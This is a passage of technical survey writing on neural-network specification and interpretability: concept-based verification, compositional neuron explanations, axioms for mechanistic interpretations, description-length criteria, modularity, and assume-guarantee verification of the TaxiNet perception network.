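Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had already used a learned predicate on a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next point a vehicle should steer towards. They attached a small classifier for "the road bends to the right" to one of the network's last layers, so they only had to verify the layers after it. They proved that the network never outputs a point to the far left when the classifier detects a right bend, provided that the neuron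 values stay within the range seen in the training data. A monitor has to check this while the car is driving. They could not prove the same for a point straight ahead.

Their main argument assumes the classifier is perfect. If it isn't, Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an input has the property and the classifier misses it. They also require the network to behave safely on any training images the classifier misses. Because γ is a share of all inputs, it can be very small for a rare concept. If 1% of images contain a stop sign and the classifier misses half of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half the stop signs.

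Classifiers could not learn some concepts this way. The one for "there is traffic in an adjacent lane" did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network discards information unrelated to its output before the last layers. If so, the failure indicates that a specification of those layers in terms of adjacent traffic would describe something they do not use.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

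Training a separate classifier for every concept requires labelled examples. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The researchers get a direction for "metallic" by averaging the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure how strongly the concept is present in an image by the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and this direction.

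Their specification language, Con-spec, has two kinds of atomic predicate. One states which class the network predicts, and the other states that one concept is stronger than another. A typical specification is:

**predict(truck) → wheels > ears**

Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, an image classifier whose 512-number embeddings have no connection to captions. They therefore fitted an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to convert these embeddings into CLIP's. On test images, the map accounted for 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings.

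The verifier works on ResNet18's embeddings rather than on pixels. It considers a box in the embedding space, whose lower and upper limits for each of the 512 numbers come from images that the network classifies as trucks. It then searches the box for a point that the network's last layer labels "truck" and that the map places nearer to "ears" than to "wheels". Every condition reduces to a linear inequality, so a solver takes only a few seconds. If no such point exists, the specification holds for every image whose embedding lies in the box.

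This proof relies on two unproved links between the formula and its English reading. CLIP's direction for "wheels" must match what people mean by wheels, and the map must preserve what ResNet18 represents. Mangal and colleagues tested both links together on images with known classes. Most of the expected comparisons for trucks held on a high share of truck images, except those involving the concept "text". They also found images on which the map clearly fails to reproduce CLIP's embedding. In one case, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship, CLIP recognised the plane, and the converted embedding came out as a ship. Concepts read through the map can therefore differ from those CLIP would find in the same image. This does not show that the map is at fault, because a good translation of ResNet18's representation should preserve its mistakes.

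Mangal and colleagues report that the properties they tried to prove held only in small regions. They often attribute violations to noise in the boxes, which can include combinations of values that no real image produces. Three of the smaller boxes for trucks and cars satisfied every specification, but each contained only a single point.

Readers can also take a term to mean more than it does. "Wheels > ears" is a comparison, so it can be true of an image that contains neither. Con-spec also has a predicate called hasCon, for "has the concept", but it only means that the concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list contains only concepts that are irrelevant to the image, so hasCon(x, wheels) is a weaker claim than "there are wheels in the picture".

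### From an English sentence to a verifier query

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) lets the user write the whole specification in English. One example from the paper is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude". An object detector then draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph, and the user approves or rejects the box. If the user approves, a program writes a query for an existing verifier, which checks whether the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from this photograph only by masking inside the box.

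A positive result proves only the query, which is weaker than the English sentence. The query covers one photograph rather than birds in general, and it requires the classification to stay the same but not to be correct. The bird classifier in the experiments was about 75% accurate, so on roughly a quarter of images the verifier could prove that a wrong answer is stable.

Elboher and colleagues checked the intermediate steps by hand. The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The detector's best single setting succeeded in 55% of cases, and in 83% of cases at least one setting did. On a table of credit applicants, where "age" is a column, this step was a lookup and succeeded in 100% of cases.

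Elboher and colleagues write that users keep the soundness of existing verifiers. This is true of the last step, verification, but a sound answer about the wrong patch of pixels doesn't answer the user's question. The approval step is therefore important. It gives a person a box on a photograph, which is easy to judge, whereas NESAL and Con-spec offer only a name. But approving one box doesn't ensure that the box on the next photograph will be right. They consider a large user study beyond the scope of their work, so there is no measurement of how often people approve a bad box or overlook the difference between "correct" and "unchanged".

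### Explaining neurons with "and", "or" and "not"

All these methods start from a human concept and search the network or its input for something that corresponds to it. An older line of research works in the opposite direction, from neuron to concept. Network Dissection (2017) gave each neuron the single label that best matched its activity. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the labels to logical formulas.

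They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their dictionary had 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts, colours and scenes, which human annotators had marked pixel by pixel in a collection of images. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and counted the neuron as active there. A formula such as "(water or river) and not blue" also picks out a set of pixels. The overlap score, called intersection over union, compares the two sets:

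**score = pixels in both sets ÷ pixels in at least one set**

A score of 1 means that the sets are identical, and a score of 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Three of the 1,105 concepts can be chained with "and", "or" and "and not" in about 12 billion ways, too many to try, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every operator and concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

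The average score rose by 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with diminishing returns after that. The final score is still low, because a score of 0.1 means that only a tenth of the pixels in the two sets combined belong to both.

Longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excluded football fields and railings. The neuron seems to detect sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and their formulas themselves, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

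"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" also applies the method to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The formulas for this model were about words, and they often exposed shortcuts. For example, one neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and pushed the model towards "contradicts". The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60 between overlap score and accuracy). In the image model, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A neuron that is easy to describe therefore doesn't necessarily help the model answer correctly.

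Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to create "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are inputs edited by hand to change a model's answer. They picked a neuron strongly connected to a class, read its formula, and edited an input to switch the neuron on or off. The neuron for non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in several networks. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the network the formula came from. For the language model, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the model wrongly answered that this contradicts a sentence about three women preparing a meal.

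These edits are better evidence than overlap, because a formula that fit the annotated images only by chance would be a poor guide to new ones. But the examples are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas report no overall success rate. When they varied the size of the pasted images, the igloo edit was fairly reliable and another was less so. They also warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

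### When a longer formula fits better

One of the formulas in Mu and Andreas is "cradle or autobus or fire escape". They interpret the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, for which the dictionary has no entry. An invented version with round numbers shows how such a formula arises. Suppose that a neuron is active on 100 image patches, and that the three objects never share a patch:

| Formula | Patches that fit | Of these, active | Overlap score |
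|---|---|---|---|
| fire escape | 40 | 30 | 30/110 = 0.27 |
| fire escape or cradle | 65 | 50 | 50/115 = 0.43 |
| fire escape or cradle or bus | 105 | 75 | 75/130 = 0.58 |
| (fire escape or cradle or bus) and not blue | 85 | 73 | 73/112 = 0.65 |
| vertical rails (missing from the dictionary) | 110 | 90 | 90/120 = 0.75 |

The fourth formula fits more than twice as well as the first. A reader can apply it to any annotated patch, but most people would struggle to say from it what the neuron detects. "Fire escape" is easy to recognise but gives the wrong idea. The best description is also short, but the search cannot find it because it can only combine the concepts it is given. For a new patch showing a garden fence, the fourth formula predicts that the neuron is inactive, while someone who has guessed "vertical rails" would predict that it is active, and would probably be right.

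Longer formulas can also score higher for a less interesting reason. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) rewrite the score as the number of matched pixels (I) divided by the sum of the neuron's active pixels and the formula's extra pixels (U). Suppose we use "or" to add a concept that doesn't overlap with the existing formula, and the neuron is active on a of the concept's pixels and inactive on m. The score changes from I/U to (I + a)/(U + m), which is higher whenever a/m is greater than I/U. At the average single-concept score of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score even if the neuron is inactive on 16 of the concept's pixels for every one on which it is active. A formula can therefore include "or tennis court" when the neuron is inactive on most tennis court pixels, which a reader would hardly expect.

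### Better searches and groups of neurons

Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) note that longer formulas can inflate the overlap score, and recommend reporting other measures with it. One is the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron is active, which would reveal the ignored tennis courts. They also object that the usual threshold keeps only a neuron's very highest activations, so they divide the activations into ranges and find a formula for each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that in some networks the weaker activations correspond to general concepts such as buildings, and the strongest to small, specific objects. By its criterion, only 15% of the neurons inspected by hand had a single meaning.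 A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore not describe the rest.

La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the beam search with a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula of a given length and form. On the most densely annotated images, the beam search had missed the best formula or chosen a different version of it for 9% of neurons in one network and 39% in another. The gains in score were small, with the average for the affected ResNet neurons rising from 0.073 to 0.077.

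The changes in wording can matter more to a reader. For one neuron, the beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but none of the available images shows one. The new search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which doesn't suggest this. The two formulas have the same overlap score because they pick out the same pixels in every available image.

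Research on language models has meanwhile moved from single neurons to groups of neurons and directions in activation space. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factors a layer's activations over many words of text into features, each a weighted combination of a small share of the neurons. The features for different weekdays, for example, share a core set of neurons and differ in a few others. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

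Shafran and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. First, they compared each feature's response to new sentences about the labelled concept with its response to neutral ones, and more than three quarters of the features responded more to the concept. Second, they amplified features while the model was writing, to see whether the text moved towards the concept. Their features did better on this second test than those from sparse autoencoders, the most common alternative. Because the labels are English phrases rather than formulas, they can express concepts that no annotator has marked, but they have no exact rule for when they are true. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the labels and scored how well the amplified text matched them, so the second test depends on how the same model interprets its own labels.

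### Familiar words that hide a mismatch

With any of these methods, a familiar label can make an explanation look better than it is. Someone who reads "bullring" when that label is wrong has a clear but false idea and no reason to look further, whereas someone who reads "neuron 37 is active" knows that they don't know what it means. La Rosa and colleagues similarly warn that partial labels can easily mislead users.

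The objection applies differently to prescriptions and descriptions. The prescription "if there is a stop sign, brake" refers to signs on the road, so the controller need not represent stop signs internally as long as it brakes for them. The specification network may not match real signs, but engineers can measure that mismatch with labelled photographs. A description, such as a label for a neuron, is a claim about the network being described, and there is no set of correct answers to compare it with.

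Publishing a measure of fit next to the label, as in "bullring, score 0.05", makes the label less misleading. But an average doesn't show where the label doesn't fit, which may be in the rare cases that matter for safety.

A stronger reply is to intervene, as in the copy-paste examples and the amplification of features. If editing the concept changes the network's behaviour as predicted, the label captures something the network uses. Such tests can still miss other things a neuron responds to. If a neuron that responds to vertical rails were labelled "fire escape", pasting in a fire escape would activate it and seem to confirm the wrong label. To find the mistake, someone would have to think of trying a fence, or a fire escape without rails.

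A larger vocabulary would also help because, as Mu and Andreas acknowledge, an explanation can't include a concept that is missing from the annotations. CLIP and language models provide a practically unlimited vocabulary, but using them means trusting another network to connect the words to images or activations.

None of these studies tested what independent readers understood from the finished explanations, so it is unknown how often people are misled in practice. The effect of meaningful names on readers would need a separate experiment. The rails neuron shows that human judgement can do more than approve an explanation at the end. The search returned a cradle, a bus and a fire escape, and Mu and Andreas had to look at the images to see what the three had in common.

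## Specifying a network's internal components one by one

A formula for a single neuron describes when the neuron is active, but not what the network does with that activity. A component specification has to cover both, so the analyst has to write a program for each stage of the network and state how the numbers passed between stages correspond to the programs' variables. For the braking controller, the analyst might claim that the first stage computes the spare distance and the second compares it with 10.

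### Translating between activations and program values

Palumbo and colleagues base their definition on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software by replacing exact values with coarser ones, such as "positive" in place of 17. They cut the network N into stages n₁, n₂ and so on, and the program P into the same number of steps, p₁, p₂ and so on. At each cut, the analyst supplies two translations:

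- αᵢ turns the activations after stage i into the values of the program's variables.
- γᵢ turns the program's values back into activations.

If the program's variable is the spare distance in whole metres, α₁ might compute it by rounding one neuron's activation, and γ₁ might set that neuron's activation to the variable's value.

The axioms compare the network with the program at every cut. In the table, Nᵢ(x) stands for the network's activations after the first i stages on input x, Pᵢ for the first i steps of the program, and Rᵢ for the network's remaining stages. α₀ translates the input.

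| Axiom | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(α₀(x)) | Run both from the start and stop after stage i. The translated activations equal the program's values. |
| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))) | Give step i the network's own values from the stage before. Its result equals what stage i produces. |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(α₀(x)))) | Run the program for i steps, translate the result into activations, and let the network finish. The output stays the same. |
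| 4. Component replaceability | N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))))) | Replace only stage i with its program. The output stays the same. |

Each equation must hold at every stage with probability at least 1 − ε, for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. A program that meets all four conditions is an ε-accurate mechanistic interpretation. With ε = 0.05, each check may fail on up to 5% of inputs.

Axiom 1 rules out a program whose intermediate values differ from the network's, even if the final answers agree. Axiom 2 identifies which step is wrong, because it tests each step on correct inputs, so earlier errors don't affect the result. Axiom 3 rules out a program that omits information the network uses later. If the later stages relied on more than the spare distance, activations rebuilt from the spare distance alone would change the brake command. Axiom 4 applies the same test to one stage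 at a time, so, like Axiom 2, it misses errors that compound from stage to stage.

An analyst can estimate ε by running test inputs and counting mismatches, without knowing the correct answers. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so their ε is slightly above zero even when they find no mismatches. They also sketch two stricter axioms but do not test them. These require that the program can be compiled back into a network with the same structure, or even the same weights.

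### A wrong account with the right outputs

Suppose that the braking controller relies on a memorised table, and that its first stage outputs 20 if the car can wait and 0 if it has to brake. The second stage brakes if this number is below 10. The analyst's program claims that the first stage computes the spare distance and that the second brakes if it is below 10. These are the first four moments of the earlier trace, when the car was still closing in:

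| Distance and speed | Program's value after step 1 | Network's value after stage 1 | Program's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 8 m/s | 22 | 20 | wait | wait |
| 22 m, 8 m/s | 14 | 20 | wait | wait |
| 14 m, 8 m/s | 6 | 0 | brake | brake |
| 8 m, 4 m/s | 6 | 0 | brake | brake |

The outputs always agree. Axiom 3 doesn't detect the mistake, because replacing the network's own values with 22, 14, 6 and 6 leaves every command unchanged. Axiom 4 doesn't detect it either, because the program's second step also gives the right commands when it receives 20, 20, 0 and 0. At the first stage, Axioms 1 and 2 are identical and require the numbers in the second and third columns to be equal. They detect the mistake because those numbers differ on all four inputs.

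The mistake would mislead an engineer who used the program to plan a change. According to the program, raising the threshold from 10 to 15 would make the car brake at the second moment, when it has 14 metres to spare. In the real network, the change would have no effect, because 20 is still above 15.

Many tests of explanations would miss this mistake. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts. In the toy network it always does, because the network and the program both then give the second input's command. Palumbo and colleagues object that the usual score for such tests does not directly compare internal values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds statistical guarantees to these tests, but it too compares the network and its explanation by their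 outputs or by a score, because most experiments measure nothing else.

### A network that checks logical formulas

The main case study uses a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a logical formula, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and predicts whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Palumbo and colleagues trained it on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

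The network has two blocks. In the first, information about the two variables of each clause moves mainly to one position in the text, so the researchers described this block as a parser that turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer. Each is active mainly for formulas that certain assignments make true. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active. With five variables there are 32 possible assignments, and the network in effect tries them all.

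Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rules for the 34 neurons in two versions. The simpler version only uses "or", as in "active if this assignment or that one makes the formula true". The fuller version comes from small decision trees and can also include "not". For neuron 29, the simple rule names one assignment, while the fuller rule adds that two others must not make the formula true. The values of ε, as percentages, were:

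| Axiom | Parser | 34 neurons, fuller rules | 34 neurons, simple rules | Final "or", after fuller rules | Final "or", after simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4. Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

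All four axioms must hold at every stage, so the worst figure determines a program's overall accuracy. The fuller program is about 0.18-accurate and the simpler one about 0.31-accurate. These figures are less bad than they look, because a formula counts as a mismatch if even one of the 34 neurons differs from its rule.

The simple rules describe the neurons less accurately but reproduce the network's answers better. An analyst who looked only at outputs would therefore choose these shorter rules and miss their inaccuracy, which can be detected only by checking them against Axioms 1 and 2.

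The translations also affect these results. The parser's near-perfect score depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order has to match, ε rises to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable, because the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second block.

A second choice is harder to defend as a convention. α₂ counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ₂ gives active neurons a value of 2 when it writes them back. Without this boost, the ε for Axiom 3 rises to 24.9% with the fuller rules and 13.5% with the simple ones. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the real network sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to answer "satisfiable". The program's plain "or" leaves out this need and the boost makes up for the omission, so someone who reads only the program would not learn about the need.

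### A network that adds in a circle

The other case study tests an account that Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. They had trained a one-block Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In their account, the network first represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies. It then combines these using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, and chooses the answer for which a sum of cosines is largest.

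Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches on their test inputs, which gives an ε of 0.0335%. However, sines and cosines are continuous, so "equal" needs a definition. For the middle step, they counted two sets of values as equal if both had the same effect on all later steps of both the program and the network. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible result.

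The lenient definition would also let the wrong account of the braking controller pass, because spare distances of 22 and 20 have the same effect on the second stage, and so do 6 and 0. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of definition limits what Axioms 1 and 2 can reveal about a network's internals. The result for modular addition confirms that the middle step has the right effect, but the network doesn't represent the program's values exactly.

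Both case studies compare programs with networks, and neither involved human readers. Palumbo and colleagues do not specify how to judge a program's readability, because they consider it subjective and dependent on the field.

### How much the translation may do

If the translations can be arbitrarily complicated, the axioms rule out much less. Suppose a network passes 1/x between two stages and the program describes the value as x. A translation α that computes 1/a from the activation a makes the program fit perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues point out that allowing only linear translations would expose the difference, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at no more than two points. Without such a restriction, they rely on analysts preferring to keep the complexity in the program, where a reader can see it.

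In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show an extreme form of this problem in causal abstraction, a related approach that tests an algorithm against a network with interchange interventions. They prove that if any invertible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart and can still produce every output.

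Their experiments went beyond the theorem. In one, language models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The algorithm for this task had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a neural network as the translation, the algorithm matched the language models perfectly on interchange interventions, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. In a smaller experiment, on whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, the most complex translation reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

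A test that an untrained network can pass gives no evidence about what a trained one has learned. With linear translations, the match for sentence completion became close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should always use linear translations, because these would miss any information that networks store non-linearly. They see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

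*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this dilemma seem less pressing in practice. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found small recurrent networks that do. This supports using linear translations by default, but most searches so far have used linear methods, which are unlikely to find exceptions.

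### Wiring diagrams and description length

Palumbo and colleagues' axioms test a division that the analyst has already chosen. Gauderis and colleagues offer a way to compare divisions using category theory, the mathematics of processes that can be chained together. They describe a model by its syntax, a diagram of boxes and wires, and its semantics, the functions that the boxes compute. A structure-preserving mapping, called a functor, assigns a function to each box so that if the diagram leads from box A to box B, the function for the whole is A's function followed by B's.

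Explanations can start from either level. The mapping I_S goes from the boxes in the diagram to human terms, and I_C goes from the functions to human terms. Gauderis and colleagues require both routes to give the same result:

**I_S = I_C ∘ ·**

The circle means "after", so the right-hand side first looks up a box's function and then explains that function. The mappings commute if the two sides always agree. In the toy controller, an analyst might label the first box "spare distance" because of its place in the diagram. But the box only outputs 20 or 0, so an analyst who looked at its function would have to call it something like "decision". The explanation is invalid because these labels disagree.

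Faithfulness requires another mapping, I_C\*, which rebuilds each function from its explanation. For every box f:

**error(f, I_C\*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε**

The analyst chooses how to measure the error. With an ordinary numerical measure, the label "spare distance" fails for the toy controller, because the rebuilt function outputs 22 where the real one outputs 20. The label would pass if the analyst measured only the effect on braking, which would be similar to using the lenient definition in the modular addition study.

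Gauderis and colleagues measure complexity in bits, as the sum of two costs:

**L(M, I_S) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I_C)**

The first term, representation complexity, is the effort needed to write down the wiring and the function of each box. The second, interpretation complexity, is the effort needed to relate those functions to human concepts, which depends on what the reader already knows.

Their worked example is a linear classifier with 64 input features, which identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire:

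| Division of the classifier | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| A shared box that feeds an animal box and a colour box | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but without the link from the shared box to the colour box | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The step from the second row to the third is a compressive refinement. It redraws the diagram without changing what the model computes, and the new description is no longer than the old one. It also separates colour from animal, so a reader can study the colour box alone.

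Fewer bits for the model don't guarantee a shorter explanation, because the new boxes may be harder to relate to human concepts. The parsimony criterion therefore compares the two changes. A refinement reduces the total exactly when

**decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int**

Here the saving is 80 bits, so the third division is better as long as its boxes take no more than 80 extra bits to interpret. This criterion follows from the definition of the total, but applying it requires a value for L_int, which Gauderis and colleagues don't measure. They state that separating the two tasks doesn't make the classifier harder to interpret, which is plausible, but the bit counts don't show it.

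### From a shorter description to a clearer explanation

Gauderis and colleagues claim that, under their criterion, compression guarantees "more concise, human-aligned explanations". Some steps in their argument have more support than others.

The first step is a theorem that the total L(M, I_S) is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible encoding of the explanation. Lowering this bound doesn't necessarily shorten that encoding. One division might have a bound of 2,000 bits and a shortest encoding of 900 bits, while another has a bound of 1,800 bits and a shortest encoding of 1,000 bits. Choosing the division with the lower bound would then give the longer explanation.

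Gauderis and colleagues link compression to human concepts by adopting a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. To build this conjecture into the measure, they propose a code that gives shorter descriptions to models expected to be interpretable, such as sparse ones. If this code ranks models in the same order as their interpretation complexity, every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion.

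This result is correct, but it assumes most of what needs to be shown. To know that a code ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, someone has to know which models are easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues reply that their formal results do not depend on the conjecture. They argue that if a model has no simpler interpretation, a search with a suitable code will reveal this by failing to compress it. That also depends on having a suitable code, and they note that the one in their worked example is not suitable.

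They cite studies in which compression led to interpretable components, which makes the link plausible. But they did not test the link on people, and they concede that standard measures of description length assume unlimited computing power and so model humans poorly. For example, LEXR's nested "until" formula is barely longer than the rule it replaces but much harder to follow. A direct test would give people two equally faithful divisions of the same network, one shorter in bits than the other, and compare how well people predict the network's outputs with each.

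### Whether networks have parts that people would recognise

A more basic objection to component specifications is that training need not divide a network into modules the way software engineers deliberately divide a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, weights and attention heads (the units through which a Transformer moves information between words) often don't correspond to meaningful roles, and it treats the choice of parts as a core open problem. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), one of the field's working assumptions is that networks implement algorithms that can be described in terms humans understand.

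Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) turned the objection into a test in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They split classifiers into smaller sub-networks, each responsible for certain classes, and set two conditions. First, the recombined parts must nearly always agree with the original on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input would alter the answer. This is stricter than preserving average accuracy, which can stay high while many borderline answers change. Second, the parts must be smaller than the original and overlap little. Language Transformers largely passed, but image classifiers often failed.

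The failures suggest that some networks are hard to divide, but they don't prove it, because another search method might find parts that this one missed. The passes show less than a component specification requires, because Lee and colleagues divide networks by class. A sub-network for "sports news" would have a recognisable job, but its inner workings could be as obscure as those of the original network.

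One reply is that researchers have looked for parts among individual neurons when they should have looked among combinations of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They concentrated on two tasks that share no computation, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for double dissociation, where disabling one part harms only the first task and disabling another harms only the second. In networks with one common type of neuron, dividing the neurons into two groups gave a dissociation index of 0.00. Using combinations of neurons instead gave an index of 0.37 for combinations at right angles to each other and 0.47 for more general linear combinations.

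A network can have separable parts even if no neuron belongs to just one of them. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. For these they mainly measured whether similar inputs ended up close together, which is weaker evidence than disabling a part. In every case, they chose the two functions in advance and trained the method to separate them. This shows that a network can support a distinction people already make, but not that it would divide the same way if no one specified the distinction. The parts are also harder to describe, since each may involve every neuron in a layer.

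*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a network's full set of weights, rather than its activations, into components and trains these components so that only some are needed for any one input. The method assumes that networks don't use all their mechanisms equally on every input. According to the paper, a network without modularity could not be divided at all.

Even where a division exists, it may not be the only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders don't give a unique decomposition, so the features they find don't settle which mechanisms the network uses. Gauderis and colleagues describe a trade-off. Methods that treat attention heads as the parts can't represent a function spread over several heads. Methods that only have to preserve the network's overall output can find such functions, but their parts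 need not correspond to any part of the original network. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms can rule out some candidates, but two quite different programs could both satisfy them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence for this approach in well-defined behaviours, such as the sentence-completion task about who received the book. Researchers have traced this behaviour to attention heads that detect repeated names, suppress them, and copy the remaining name. But Palumbo and colleagues could not fully test this account against their axioms because it leaves key steps unspecified, such as whether the network suppresses a name by its identity or by its position in the sentence.

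Redundancy is another difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems necessary. Palumbo and colleagues note that a wrong description of one head can go unnoticed in the same way, because the other head still supplies the right information. They propose replacing every combination of components, but cannot yet do this efficiently.

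Their case studies also show that a part can be easy to specify without being familiar. People don't normally add numbers using cosines, but a reader who knows trigonometry can follow each step. Neuron 29 in the logic network is harder to understand. Its fuller rule has three conditions that are exact and easy to check, but they don't explain why the neuron selects those three assignments.

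## Combining component specifications into a claim about the whole network

Someone can understand every component specification of a system and still be wrong about the system, because each specification describes its part only for certain inputs. Suppose the braking controller now gets its distance from a perception network that uses a camera. Engineers have shown that the network's estimate is never off by more than 3 metres in daylight, and that the controller stops the car in time if the estimate is off by at most 2 metres. These results don't guarantee that the car stops in time, even in daylight, because the estimate could be off by 2.5 metres. The first result also doesn't cover driving at night.

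Component specifications imply a conclusion about the whole network only if each specification guarantees what the next one assumes, for every input that the next component can receive.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists write conditional promises as triples. The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever component M belongs to a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also has property P. The simplest rule for joining two components is:

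**If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.**

The symbol ∥ means that the components run together, and "true" means there is no assumption. For the car, M₁ is the controller with the car's physics, M₂ is the camera with the perception network, A is "the estimate is off by at most 2 metres", and P is "the car stops in time".

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. Its 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

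Nobody had written an assumption for TaxiNet, because engineers train such networks on labelled images without a specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore left the network out and computed what the rest of the system needs from it. Their coarsest model divides the taxiway into three strips and the plane's heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. Their program allows any estimate, however wrong, and explores every movement that could result. It then rules out each estimate that could lead to an error before the next estimate arrives. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption. Within the model, a perception component keeps the plane safe exactly when it satisfies this assumption.

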